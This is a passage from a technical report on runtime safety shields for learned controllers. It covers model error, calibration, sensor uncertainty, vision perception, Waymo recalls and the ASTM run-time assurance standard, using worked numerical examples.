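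The braking car shows how much this matters. At 20 metres per second and 36.4 metres from the obstacle, its shield accepts 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, because brakes that deliver 6 metres per second squared can still stop the car in time. Suppose rain has halved the grip, so that the brakes deliver only 3. After accelerating, the car is 34.4 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.3 metres per second. Even if it brakes fully from then on, its speed v at the obstacle satisfies

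v² = 20.3² − 2 × 3 × 34.4 ≈ 206

so it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The shield has followed its rule exactly. To allow for the weaker brakes in advance, it would have had to demand 70.7 metres before accepting the acceleration: 2.0 for the cycle and 68.7 for the stop.

The shield can detect the problem after one period of braking, when the car should have slowed to 19.7 metres per second but is still travelling at 20.0. The car is 32.4 metres from the obstacle and needs 33.3 metres to stop according to the shield's formula, which puts it outside the envelope. The proof rules this out under full braking, so the model must be wrong. By then, however, the car actually needs 66.7 metres to stop and cannot avoid the collision.

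### An unfamiliar rule and a weaker robot

One recent experiment shows what a shield's guarantee can and cannot withstand. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) uses diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions and can therefore propose several plans for the same situation. Its method, CAST, draws eight sequences, checks each against a barrier condition, and executes the one that passes and that a learned critic rates highest. If none passes, CAST falls back on a conventional filter.

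In one task, a simulated wheeled robot drives down a corridor and can pass an obstacle on either side. Moroncelli and Roveda added a forbidden zone, absent from training, on one of the two routes. Without protection, the policies entered the zone in 50% of runs. With CAST and an exact model of the robot, they never entered it in 1,500 runs.

In the next test, the robot's actuators were 30% weaker than the model assumed, and the worst of the three policies now entered the zone in 38% of runs. Two extended versions of CAST reduced this rate. One also simulates whether the policy will keep finding acceptable actions over its next eight decisions, and it cut the rate to 6.4%. The other learns to predict this from recorded runs, and it cut the rate to 1.6%. Looking further ahead probably kept the robot away from places where it needed its full strength, but the proof still did not apply.

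### Allowing for more in advance

The most direct remedy is to enlarge the disturbance set. If the proof covers every braking strength from 3 to 6 metres per second squared, the car is safe in the rain, but it must keep the same distance on a dry road as on a wet one. With 36.4 metres of clear road, the shield would allow full acceleration only up to 14.2 metres per second instead of 20.

It is also hard to decide how slippery a road the proof should cover. On ice that limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 208 metres to stop. A shield that allowed for this all year round would make the car almost useless in town, but a proof that assumes braking of at least 3 metres per second squared guarantees nothing at 2.9. The designer can instead exclude ice from the operational design domain, but then something has to recognise ice before the car drives onto it.

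### Estimating the model from data

Measurements can replace a guess about how bad conditions might get. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields for plants with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. They try every action many times in every state, count how often each next state follows, and compute a confidence interval for each probability. They then design the shield for the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals.

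The intervals stay wide for rare events. Suppose a robot takes the same action 10,000 times from the same state and never ends up in a forbidden state. The upper end of the 95% interval that they use (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is

1 − 0.025^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00037

or about one in 2,700. If the robot takes 1,000 such steps, the shield has to allow for a 31% chance of failure, even though nobody has ever seen one. To bring the bound for this one action down to one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion failure-free samples, because the arithmetic is almost the same as for failure-free flight hours.

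A plant also has many transitions, and one wrong interval can invalidate the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct together. With 1,000 possible transitions, the allowed probability of error for each interval falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, which raises the bound in the example from 0.00037 to 0.00106.

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. One of the two versions therefore assumes that the designer already knows which transitions can occur. The other assumes a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 0.001, 10,000 identical results rule out any other result at the 95% level, because all other results together have a probability of at most 0.00037, which is below the minimum. But this assumption excludes the kind of rare event that worries an authority, such as a conveyor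 belt that jumps two cells once in a million steps.

The simpler alternative is to treat the observed frequencies as exact. Suppose an action fails 1% of the time and the designer tries it ten times. The designer has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and a shield built on the observed rate of zero would treat the action as perfectly safe. The confidence interval would instead allow for a risk of up to 31%, which is far too pessimistic but errs on the safe side.

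Their shield also avoids a problem that Heck and colleagues identified. In the left-right example, chance sends the robot to one side, and the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require the policy to output, before each step, how it would divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. With a limit of 50% and equal chances, it can assign a risk of 100% to the left and zero to the right. If the data show only that the chance of going left is between 40% and 60%, the shield uses 60% and caps the risk on the left at 0.5/0.6, or 83%. They prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. Under some further conditions, they also prove that the shield reduces reward by almost nothing compared with the best safe policy. A policy that outputs only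 actions must be extended to output the division of risk too, and in their experiments a heuristic chose that division.

They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever they could be built. Shields based on point estimates often fell short of it with small and moderate samples, although their policies often earned high rewards. In one version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could guarantee the required probability. With more data, the robust shields became less restrictive, and rewards came close to those of a shield built with the true probabilities.

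These measurements are a weak check on the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and 15 safe episodes in a row show only that the failure rate is below 18% at 95% confidence. The samples also came from a simulator of the same plant that the shield protected. A confidence interval covers the error from having too few samples but not a change in the plant, and collecting more samples from the original plant would not fix that.

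Reusing data can also invalidate the confidence level. A program that enlarges the envelope as data arrive will tend to add states that look safe partly by luck, and testing them on the same data cannot reveal the mistake. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose finding a larger envelope with one dataset and certifying it with an independent one, which neither the learning algorithm nor the search may use. The shield adopts the new envelope only if it passes. The procedure can only extend an existing guarantee, because it needs an initial envelope that is already safe. Each certification can still be wrong with some small probability, and these probabilities add up over many updates.

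### Conformal calibration

Many shields have to forecast something for which nobody has a model, such as where a pedestrian will walk. Conformal calibration turns a forecaster of any quality into one with a statistical margin. The designer runs it on recorded cases, measures the error in each, and sorts the errors. For n recorded cases and an allowed failure rate ε, the margin is the error at position

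k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

in the sorted list. With 99 cases and a failure rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The new case makes 100, and if it is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin. At least 19 cases are needed for a rate of 5%, since with fewer the formula asks for an error beyond the end of the list.

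The argument requires the recorded cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Cases drawn independently under unchanged conditions are exchangeable, but 99 recordings from dry days and a new case in the rain are not. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so it also covers a bad forecaster, which gets a wide margin.

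The 95% is also an average over many possible sets of recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a known result for the more practical case where a designer has one set and keeps using it. With 99 recordings, a margin's true success rate varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an unlucky set could give 91%.

A designer must also decide what counts as one case, because a margin that rarely fails at any one step can still fail often over a whole run. Moroncelli and Roveda measured this on a simulated robot arm that moves a can while an obstacle sweeps across its path. When they calibrated the margins separately for each step at 99%, the forecast error exceeded its margin in 57% of runs under CAST. They then treated each run as one case, using its largest scaled error, and set an allowed failure rate of 5%. The margins became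 30% wider, and the error exceeded them in 4.5% of runs. The share of runs that completed the task safely fell from 70% to 64%.

The theorem bounds the probability of a violation by the calibrated 5% plus the probability that the arm itself departs too far from its predicted path. Nobody calibrated that second probability, which was 12% in the test. The resulting bound of 17% is much weaker than the 5% a reader might expect, although the arm had no collisions in the 200 runs.

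The theorem also covers only actions that passed the check. In a separate task, a simulated pedestrian crosses the wheeled robot's corridor. When no action was acceptable, CAST originally executed a filter's correction even if the correction also failed the check. With margins for whole runs, 60% of runs succeeded. When the robot instead followed the braking plan approved with its last acceptable action, 81% succeeded, but contacts rose from 0.7% to 1.3% of runs. With the braking plan and these margins, every contact in the comparison happened when the pedestrian walked into the stopped robot, which the certificate does not cover.

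### Hazards that react to the robot

The proof depends on the simulated pedestrian ignoring the robot. If a hazard moves the same way whatever the robot does, one set of recordings is valid for every controller. Real pedestrians watch the car and may cross in front of a slow one but wait for a fast one, so recordings made with one controller are not exchangeable with cases met by another.

Calibration itself can cause the change. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a car, computes a margin and gives it to the planner. The car then keeps a greater distance and the pedestrians respond differently, so the recordings are out of date. New recordings give a new margin, which changes the car's behaviour again.

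In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulate a pedestrian who moves away from the car, more strongly the closer it gets. They deliberately leave this reaction out of the forecaster. The margin around the forecast was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs, but a margin calculated once, from pedestrians who did not react, did so in almost none. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed almost completely in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only once the margin had stopped changing. The planner loses its guarantee when the pedestrian leaves the predicted region, although this does not necessarily lead to a collision, especially if the pedestrian is moving away from the car.

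Their remedy adds an allowance for the reaction before the car changes its plan. Let r be the current margin, q the margin that the latest recordings support, and κ a limit on how much the forecast error can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. When q is smaller than r, the next margin must satisfy

r_next = q + κ(r − r_next), which gives r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a test with a drone flying among five others, the initial margin was 8 metres, the recordings supported a margin of 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore 3.82 metres, of which 2.51 metres allowed for how the other drones might respond to the new plan. After five updates, the margin had fallen to about 1 metre. In the pedestrian test, the same method kept the path inside the margin at the required rate throughout.

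The method needs a margin that is safe at the start and a known limit on how strongly others react, so that a small change in the car's plan causes only a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's path. A pedestrian who steps out if the car is doing 8 metres per second but waits if it is doing 9 could exceed any reasonable limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the reaction from data when it is unknown, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy. They also prove that, under some further conditions, the margins settle if κ is below one third. The proof does not cover the drone test, where κ was 0.6, but the margin settled there anyway. The drone test was mild, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and none of the methods compared, including those without the allowance, caused any.

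Binny and Dixit call a shift that the robot causes by changing its own controller "endogenous". To handle it, they calibrate the margin, deploy the new controller, record again, and repeat until the margin stops changing. Their proof that this works requires each round to change the margin less than the one before. If each change is half as large as the last, the process converges quickly, but if each is 20% larger, it may never converge. In simulations with two and three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other uses of conformal prediction. The safety guarantee applies only to the final, stable controller, so the robot needs some other protection while it makes the earlier recordings.

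### Adapting during operation

A shield can also update its model while the plant is running. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider plants with a property that the sensors do not measure, such as friction or gravity, and that can differ from one run to the next. Before deployment, they train a set of networks g₁, …, g_k on many versions of the plant. The prediction for the next state is a weighted sum,

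next state ≈ b₁g₁(state, action) + … + b_k g_k(state, action)

During operation, a least-squares fit to recent observations finds the weights. This takes little computing time and leaves the networks unchanged. Both the policy and the shield receive the new weights. The shield then predicts the result of each of several actions the policy might take, adds a conformal margin, and rejects any action whose result comes too close to danger.

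For the car, a single weight could represent the grip. If a full brake command should slow the car by 0.6 metres per second in one period but slows it by only 0.3, the weight is one half. But the shield can estimate this weight only when the car brakes. If the driver last braked hard before the rain began, the recent observations contain no information about the new grip. In the opening example, the first informative measurement arrived after the collision had become unavoidable.

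An adaptive shield is therefore safer if it starts from a pessimistic model and relaxes as evidence arrives, as Feng and colleagues' shield for trains does. This approach still assumes that conditions stay the same after the measurement. For example, a car may measure good grip on one street and then hit ice on the next.

The conformal margin has a similar difficulty, since a changing plant does not produce exchangeable cases. Adaptive versions widen the margin after a forecast fails and narrow it while forecasts succeed. They can control the long-run share of failures, but they cannot guarantee that the next forecast will hold. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues prove a theorem that is also about a long-run average, relating the average rate of unsafe steps to the prediction error. In a loop that runs ten times a second, an average rate of 0.001 amounts to one unsafe step every 100 seconds.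 In simulated robot tasks, including some with values of the hidden property absent from training, their method had fewer violations than other safe-learning methods.

### Eight algorithms and unseen patients

The system an insulin controller regulates differs from patient to patient, because people vary in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses this variation to test eight algorithms that train a policy under a limit on expected safety cost. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient, who may not follow the advice. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults.

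For each of these nine groups, they trained every algorithm on a single patient and then tested it on unseen patients. The main measure is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time on the training patients, but only 74% to 78% on unseen patients. The loss was 8 to 13 percentage points, where ten points equals 2.4 hours a day. For all seven, a separate index of clinical risk rose above 5, the study's example of a safety limit. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on its training patients and did slightly better on new ones. Training on one patient at a time probably made the gap larger than training on a varied group would have, but it imitates the shortage of patient data that a developer might face.

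They then added a shield without retraining the policies. A neural model predicts glucose up to two hours ahead, and fits itself to each patient by the same kind of weighted sum as in the earlier work on friction and gravity. The shield takes the doses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with the possible meals, and penalises any combination that the model expects to push glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. The results on unseen patients were:

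| Type of diabetes | Average gain in time in range | Smallest and largest gain | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 points | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 points | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 points | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 of 8 |

The shield usually helped, but how much it helped varied widely. Large swings in glucose are harmful in themselves, so the three algorithms that made glucose more variable in patients without a pump may have done some harm even as they increased time in range.

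A shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with large doses of insulin, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. Fixed rules did better than the predictive shield for some of the weakest policies, because the predictive shield only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy already favours, and a bad policy favours few good ones.

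These gains are empirical. Kwon and colleagues prove that a dose which passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with high probability, but only if the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. The model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, but this does not establish how often it makes large errors on patients unlike those in its training data.

The shield also makes risky doses less likely without ruling them out, because it lowers a dose's score by only a finite amount before the policy chooses at random. If the policy gave a risky dose a 90% probability and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 on the shield's logarithmic scale would still leave a 5.7% chance of choosing the risky dose.

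Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In this range, small forecast errors made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending sugar, so they leave the decision to the policy. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and gives fast-acting carbohydrate. But low blood sugar starts at 70, so a patient whose glucose is 75 and falling gets no protection from the forecast, and the fixed rule applies only after their blood sugar is already low.

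The model can infer a patient's insulin sensitivity from recent readings, because they already reflect it. Kwon and colleagues warn that the model may fail after an unreported meal or sudden stress, which don't show up in the readings until glucose has begun to change.

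## What happens when the shield's information is wrong?

A shield checks an estimate of the plant's state, computed from sensor readings that are slightly wrong and slightly old. But the safety proof requires the true state to be inside the envelope, so an error in the estimate can make the shield fail even if its model of the plant is perfect.

### Errors and delays

The braking car needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose its sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 2 metres. When the reading reaches 33.3 metres and the shield applies full braking, the car is really only 31.3 metres away. Its speed v at the obstacle satisfies

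v² = 2 × 6 × 2 = 24

so it hits the obstacle at about 4.9 metres per second. The initial speed does not appear in this formula, so a faster car with the same error would hit at the same speed.

The error caused by a delay grows with speed. If a sensor reading is 0.2 seconds old, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has moved 4 metres since then, and a car travelling at 30 has moved 6. A 4-metre error at the edge of the envelope leads to an impact at 6.9 metres per second. The shield can correct for a known delay by predicting the present state, but it needs a margin for a delay that varies.

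If every error has a known limit, the designer can widen the envelope to cover the worst case. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the readings can be up to 0.2 seconds old. When the instruments show 20 metres per second, the car could be doing 20.5. At that speed, it could have travelled 4.1 metres since the reading and would need another 35.0 metres to stop. With the 2-metre distance error added, the shield must brake when the distance reading falls to 41.1 metres, which is 7.8 metres sooner than with perfect information.

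### Not knowing which way to steer

Margins work well for braking because every possible state calls for the same action. Steering is harder because the right direction can depend on the robot's true position. Suppose a robot is heading for a post and its estimate puts it 10 centimetres left of the post's centre, with an error of up to 30 centimetres. Passing on the left is shorter if the estimate is right, but if the robot is actually 20 centimetres right of centre, steering left takes it across the front of the post.

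*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two established kinds of filter that fail in opposite ways when the state estimate is wrong. A point-based filter checks the action at the estimated state and adds a margin, but it tends to allow collisions as the error grows. A set-based filter looks for one action that is safe in every state the robot could be in, and it becomes far too cautious when those states call for opposite turns.

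Their own filter is a compromise. In each state s, a barrier condition has the form

a(s) + b(s)u ≥ 0

where u is the steering command, a(s) covers everything that does not depend on the command, and b(s) gives the command's effect on safety. The new filter uses the worst value of a over all possible states but takes b from the estimate alone. Suppose the worst a is −0.5, and b is 1 if the robot is left of the post and −1 if it is right of it. The estimate says left, so the filter requires u to be at least 0.5. If the robot is really on the right, a command of 0.5 gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which breaks the condition.

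After choosing an action, the filter can check whether that action would satisfy the condition in every possible state. If it would, the filter has a proof, but a set-based filter would also have accepted the action. The only additional actions the compromise allows are therefore ones for which it has no proof.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In simulations of a simple planar robot and a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the new filter prevented collisions, while other robust filters allowed them or were too cautious. Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the formal guarantee. With this version, a four-legged robot crossed a field of obstacles despite errors in its position estimate that caused it to collide when using a standard filter.

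The size of the error can also change during a run. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robot tracks its position with a camera and motion sensors. The error grows between satellite position fixes, so a constant margin can be larger than necessary. The paper's filter adapts the margin during operation and kept a tracked robot safe in an outdoor test.

### Remembering what the sensors no longer show

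A shield can reduce its uncertainty by combining readings. It keeps a set of all states that are consistent with what it has observed so far, and updates the set in each period:

1. Move every state in the set forward by one period, allowing for every possible disturbance.
2. Delete the states that the new reading rules out.
3. Permit an action only if it is safe from every state that remains.

Suppose the first reading puts the obstacle between 38 and 42 metres away, and the car covers between 1.95 and 2.05 metres in the next period. The obstacle must now be between 35.95 and 40.05 metres away. If the new reading gives a range of 35 to 39 metres, only 35.95 to 39 is consistent with both the prediction and the reading. If the sensor instead fails for a second after the first reading, the range becomes 17.5 to 22.5 metres, which is wider than before but still usable.

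The set must also include hazards that the sensors cannot detect. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, point out that standard barrier functions assume the safety margin is known everywhere, which is false when sensors have limited range. Their filter phases in the condition for each obstacle as it comes within range. For the braking car, the sensor range must be at least the stopping distance. With a range of 50 metres, the car must stay below √(12 × 50), or 24.5 metres per second. In fog that cuts the range to 15 metres, the limit is 13.4 metres per second. Zhong and colleagues, whose shield relies on an estimate of which space is free, explicitly exclude sensor blind spots from their guarantee.

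According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo driverless taxi had a collision after it followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly hid the officer from view. A rule such as "stay stopped until the officer waves you on" requires the car to remember an officer it cannot see. Waymo had updated its software by 6 November.

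### When one fault defeats both controllers

No safety margin helps if the camera misses the obstacle completely. The policy then accelerates because the road looks empty, and a shield that uses the same camera allows it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can also come from a shared map, clock or learned representation (the list of numbers a network computes to summarise an image). The survey *Towards Safe World Models* similarly notes that in learned world models, shared representations and data can make several components fail together.

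Some recent shields depend on learned visual representations. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) compares five general-purpose vision networks as the basis for a safety filter and finds that further training on the safety task substantially improves collision avoidance. But if the policy and the filter use the same vision network, both may fail to detect the same object.

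The usual remedy is a second sensor that works differently, such as radar beside a camera. The designer must then decide what the shield does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1% of checks, and the errors are independent:

| When the shield brakes | Obstacles missed | Checks with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an obstacle (no second sensor) | 1% | 1% |
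| Either of two sensors reports one | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both sensors report one | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors report one | 0.03% | 0.03% |

These figures depend heavily on the sensors' misses being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, the miss rate for "either of two" rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

Conventional code can also check readings before the shield uses them. The aviation standard for run-time assurance assigns this job to a component called the input manager. The code can reject a reading that is too old, outside the sensor's range or inconsistent with earlier ones. In the example above, a reading of 43 to 47 metres would not overlap the predicted range of 35.95 to 40.05 metres, so either the reading or one of the assumptions must be wrong. But such checks can't catch a reading that is wrong but plausible,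 such as an image of an empty road.

### Why a camera's error is hard to bound

Proving a limit on a vision network's error requires knowing every image that each true state could produce. No formula gives these images, because they also depend on light, weather and everything else in view. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) observes that control methods designed to tolerate perception errors usually assume a limit instead of deriving one.

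They derive a limit for a special case, a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway marking. From the object's geometry and the camera's focal length, they calculate which pixels the object would fill from any camera position. They use these calculated images to train a network that estimates the camera's position, and to certify the network's error over a whole region, including positions not in the training data.

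Geometry limits how small the certified error can be. Suppose a stop sign 0.75 metres wide fills 25 pixels at a distance of 30 metres. At 31.25 metres it fills 24, so judging by width alone, a difference of one pixel corresponds to more than a metre of distance. At 10 metres the sign fills 75 pixels, and one pixel corresponds to about 14 centimetres. If two positions that are far apart produce the same image, as can happen with a symmetrical sign, no network can distinguish them, and the method has to exclude some orientations.

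In tests with an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures, the network's estimates of its position relative to a traffic sign were consistent with the certified limit. The certificate requires the whole sign to be visible and the real image to differ only slightly from the calculated one, so it doesn't cover a sign half hidden by a branch. It also doesn't cover pedestrians, who have no fixed flat shape.

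For less regular scenes, researchers replace the camera with a learned image generator, as they did in the proofs about taxiing aircraft. Those proofs hold only for images the generator can produce. The model in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) produces one image for each state, which avoids some artificial variation that earlier generators introduced. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a model of this general kind to emergency braking, where one network estimates the distance from a camera image and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. As of September 2026, the paper described that benchmark as still open.

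*VISION-SLS* (2026) builds a perception-based controller with a hard safety guarantee, provided that its limit on the perception error is valid. In tests based on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser range readings, the controller was safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. In another test, it took a detour through an area where its perception was more accurate. The method estimates the error limit from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and new conditions can invalidate it, as they can any calibrated margin.

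### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Since nobody can bound a vision network's error in all conditions, designers add a monitor that flags when the network's output should not be relied on. Some monitors check whether simple measurements, such as the time of day or visibility, fall within the operational design domain. Others compare each image with the training data. A third kind uses the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, as in the Airbus-funded *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025).

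Learned monitors can miss many dangerous situations. Zhong and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a robot's planned motion would end in a collision. In simulation, their full system reduced the share of collisions that the network missed from 21% to 14%. They use these predictions only to rank actions that a conventional shield has already permitted, so a missed collision does not remove the shield's protection. A monitor that checks whether the shield's own camera is reliable has no such backup. If dangerous conditions arose once in 1,000 hours and the monitor missed 14% of them, one would go undetected about every 7,000 hours.

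A lower alarm threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks ten images a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them would interrupt the controller 36 times an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this number but adds delay. The reduction is limited because successive images are nearly identical and tend to produce the same mistake.

### Following a runway centreline by camera

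NASA has studied these choices for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) describes a camera on the right wing and a network that uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer at a constant low speed. All the tests took place in a flight simulator.

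Each run took about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours. To save time, a statistical program chose each new test where the result was likely to reveal the most about the boundary between good and bad performance. The tests compared two networks. The first was accurate overall but slightly biased on one side of the centreline. The second was better on that side but made substantial errors far out on the other. Both steered satisfactorily when connected to the controller, which tolerated their errors.

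With a patch of dirt on the lens, the first network still did very well for most positions of the patch but failed when the dirt covered certain critical spots. The second did worse overall but was less sensitive to where the dirt was. He and Schumann therefore use a monitor that switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of the critical spots. If neither network is suitable, the monitor switches to an assured fallback.

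Another rule in their design handles blurred images. It switches to the second network only if all of these conditions hold:

- Centreline tracking is on.
- The second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.
- It is later than 11:00 local time.
- The image has been too blurred for at least 10 seconds.

The waiting times prevent rapid switching back and forth, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would travel 50 metres using blurred images before the switch. Both networks also use the same camera, so switching helps with a weakness of one network but not when the lens is completely covered. In that case, the fallback needs another source of information.

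The monitor's rules come from the simulated runs, so the regions where each network performs well are statistical estimates, not proved limits. The paper does not report the monitor's missed-detection or false-alarm rates, which an authority would need to judge it.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

A rule against driving in a closed lane works only if the car recognises that the lane is closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes cases where Waymo cars failed to do so. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

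Waymo says the May incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is an error in the car's information, since the second is a bad ranking of rules. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made the car slow down even when it detects only that it *may* be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures, which does not depend on the car's cameras. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

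The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

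Waymo attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy at the end of November. A recognition failure like the one in Phoenix is a plausible cause, but the company has confirmed it only for the spring. Phil Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, had already criticised the company's approach after the first recall, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. The later incidents support his criticism, because correcting the known cases did not prevent new ones.

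### When no safe action is left

Recognising a hazard helps only if there is still time to respond. The braking car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so if it first recognises a row of cones from 50 metres, it will reach them at about 17 metres per second. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind.

A system can also respond wrongly to a hazard it has detected correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars on faster roads that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane, slow down, and then drive into the water.

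Once the plant is outside its envelope, the shield can no longer guarantee safety, but it can still reduce the harm. The car with the 2-metre error hits the obstacle with 6% of the energy it had when it started braking. Remote help from a person works better once the car has stopped, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in the ten seconds someone might need to understand the situation.

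Keeping the plant out of situations that it might recognise too late is more dependable. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for the flooding problem. It responded to the closed-lane problem by temporarily staying off freeways. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back.

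## What do certifying authorities accept?

California regulators want evidence about how Waymo's cars behave on the road. Aviation authorities also examine how the developer built each part, and the evidence that standards such as DO-178C require is hard to produce for a neural network. One published aviation standard avoids this problem by applying assurance to a runtime shield instead of the network. European regulators are drafting rules that would require evidence about the network itself.

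### The ASTM standard for run-time assurance

ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, issued the first edition of standard F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. The committee had drones in mind, but the scope also allows use in crewed aircraft and ground systems.

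The standard refers to the learned controller as a complex function. This can be any component that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, including an ordinary car part whose source code is unavailable. Four assured parts surround it. ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), defines them as follows:

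- The input manager accepts both trusted and untrusted data, checks them, and passes on only data that the other parts can rely on. One check compares independent measurements using a known model. For example, if a drone's speed sensor reads 10 metres per second but its position changes by 50 metres in a second, one of the two is wrong.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function, or both, and decides which controller should be in charge.
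- The switch passes on the output of the controller that the monitor has selected.
- The recovery function, or backup controller, keeps the aircraft in a safe state. There can be more than one.

A human can be either the complex function or a recovery function. In the standard's first worked example, a ground-collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS, the pilot can be the complex function.

ASTM distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole shield, so the threshold must leave time to recover. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and is climbing at 5 metres per second. Reading the sensors takes 0.2 seconds, deciding takes 0.1, and starting the recovery takes 0.2. The drone climbs 2.5 metres in that half-second. If the recovery function can slow the climb by 2.5 metres per second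 squared, the drone rises another 5 metres before it levels off, so the monitor must act at 112.5 metres. At a climb rate of 2 metres per second, it could wait until 118.2 metres. The standard allows either a threshold that varies like this or a fixed one, which would have to suit the fastest climb.

### Coverage

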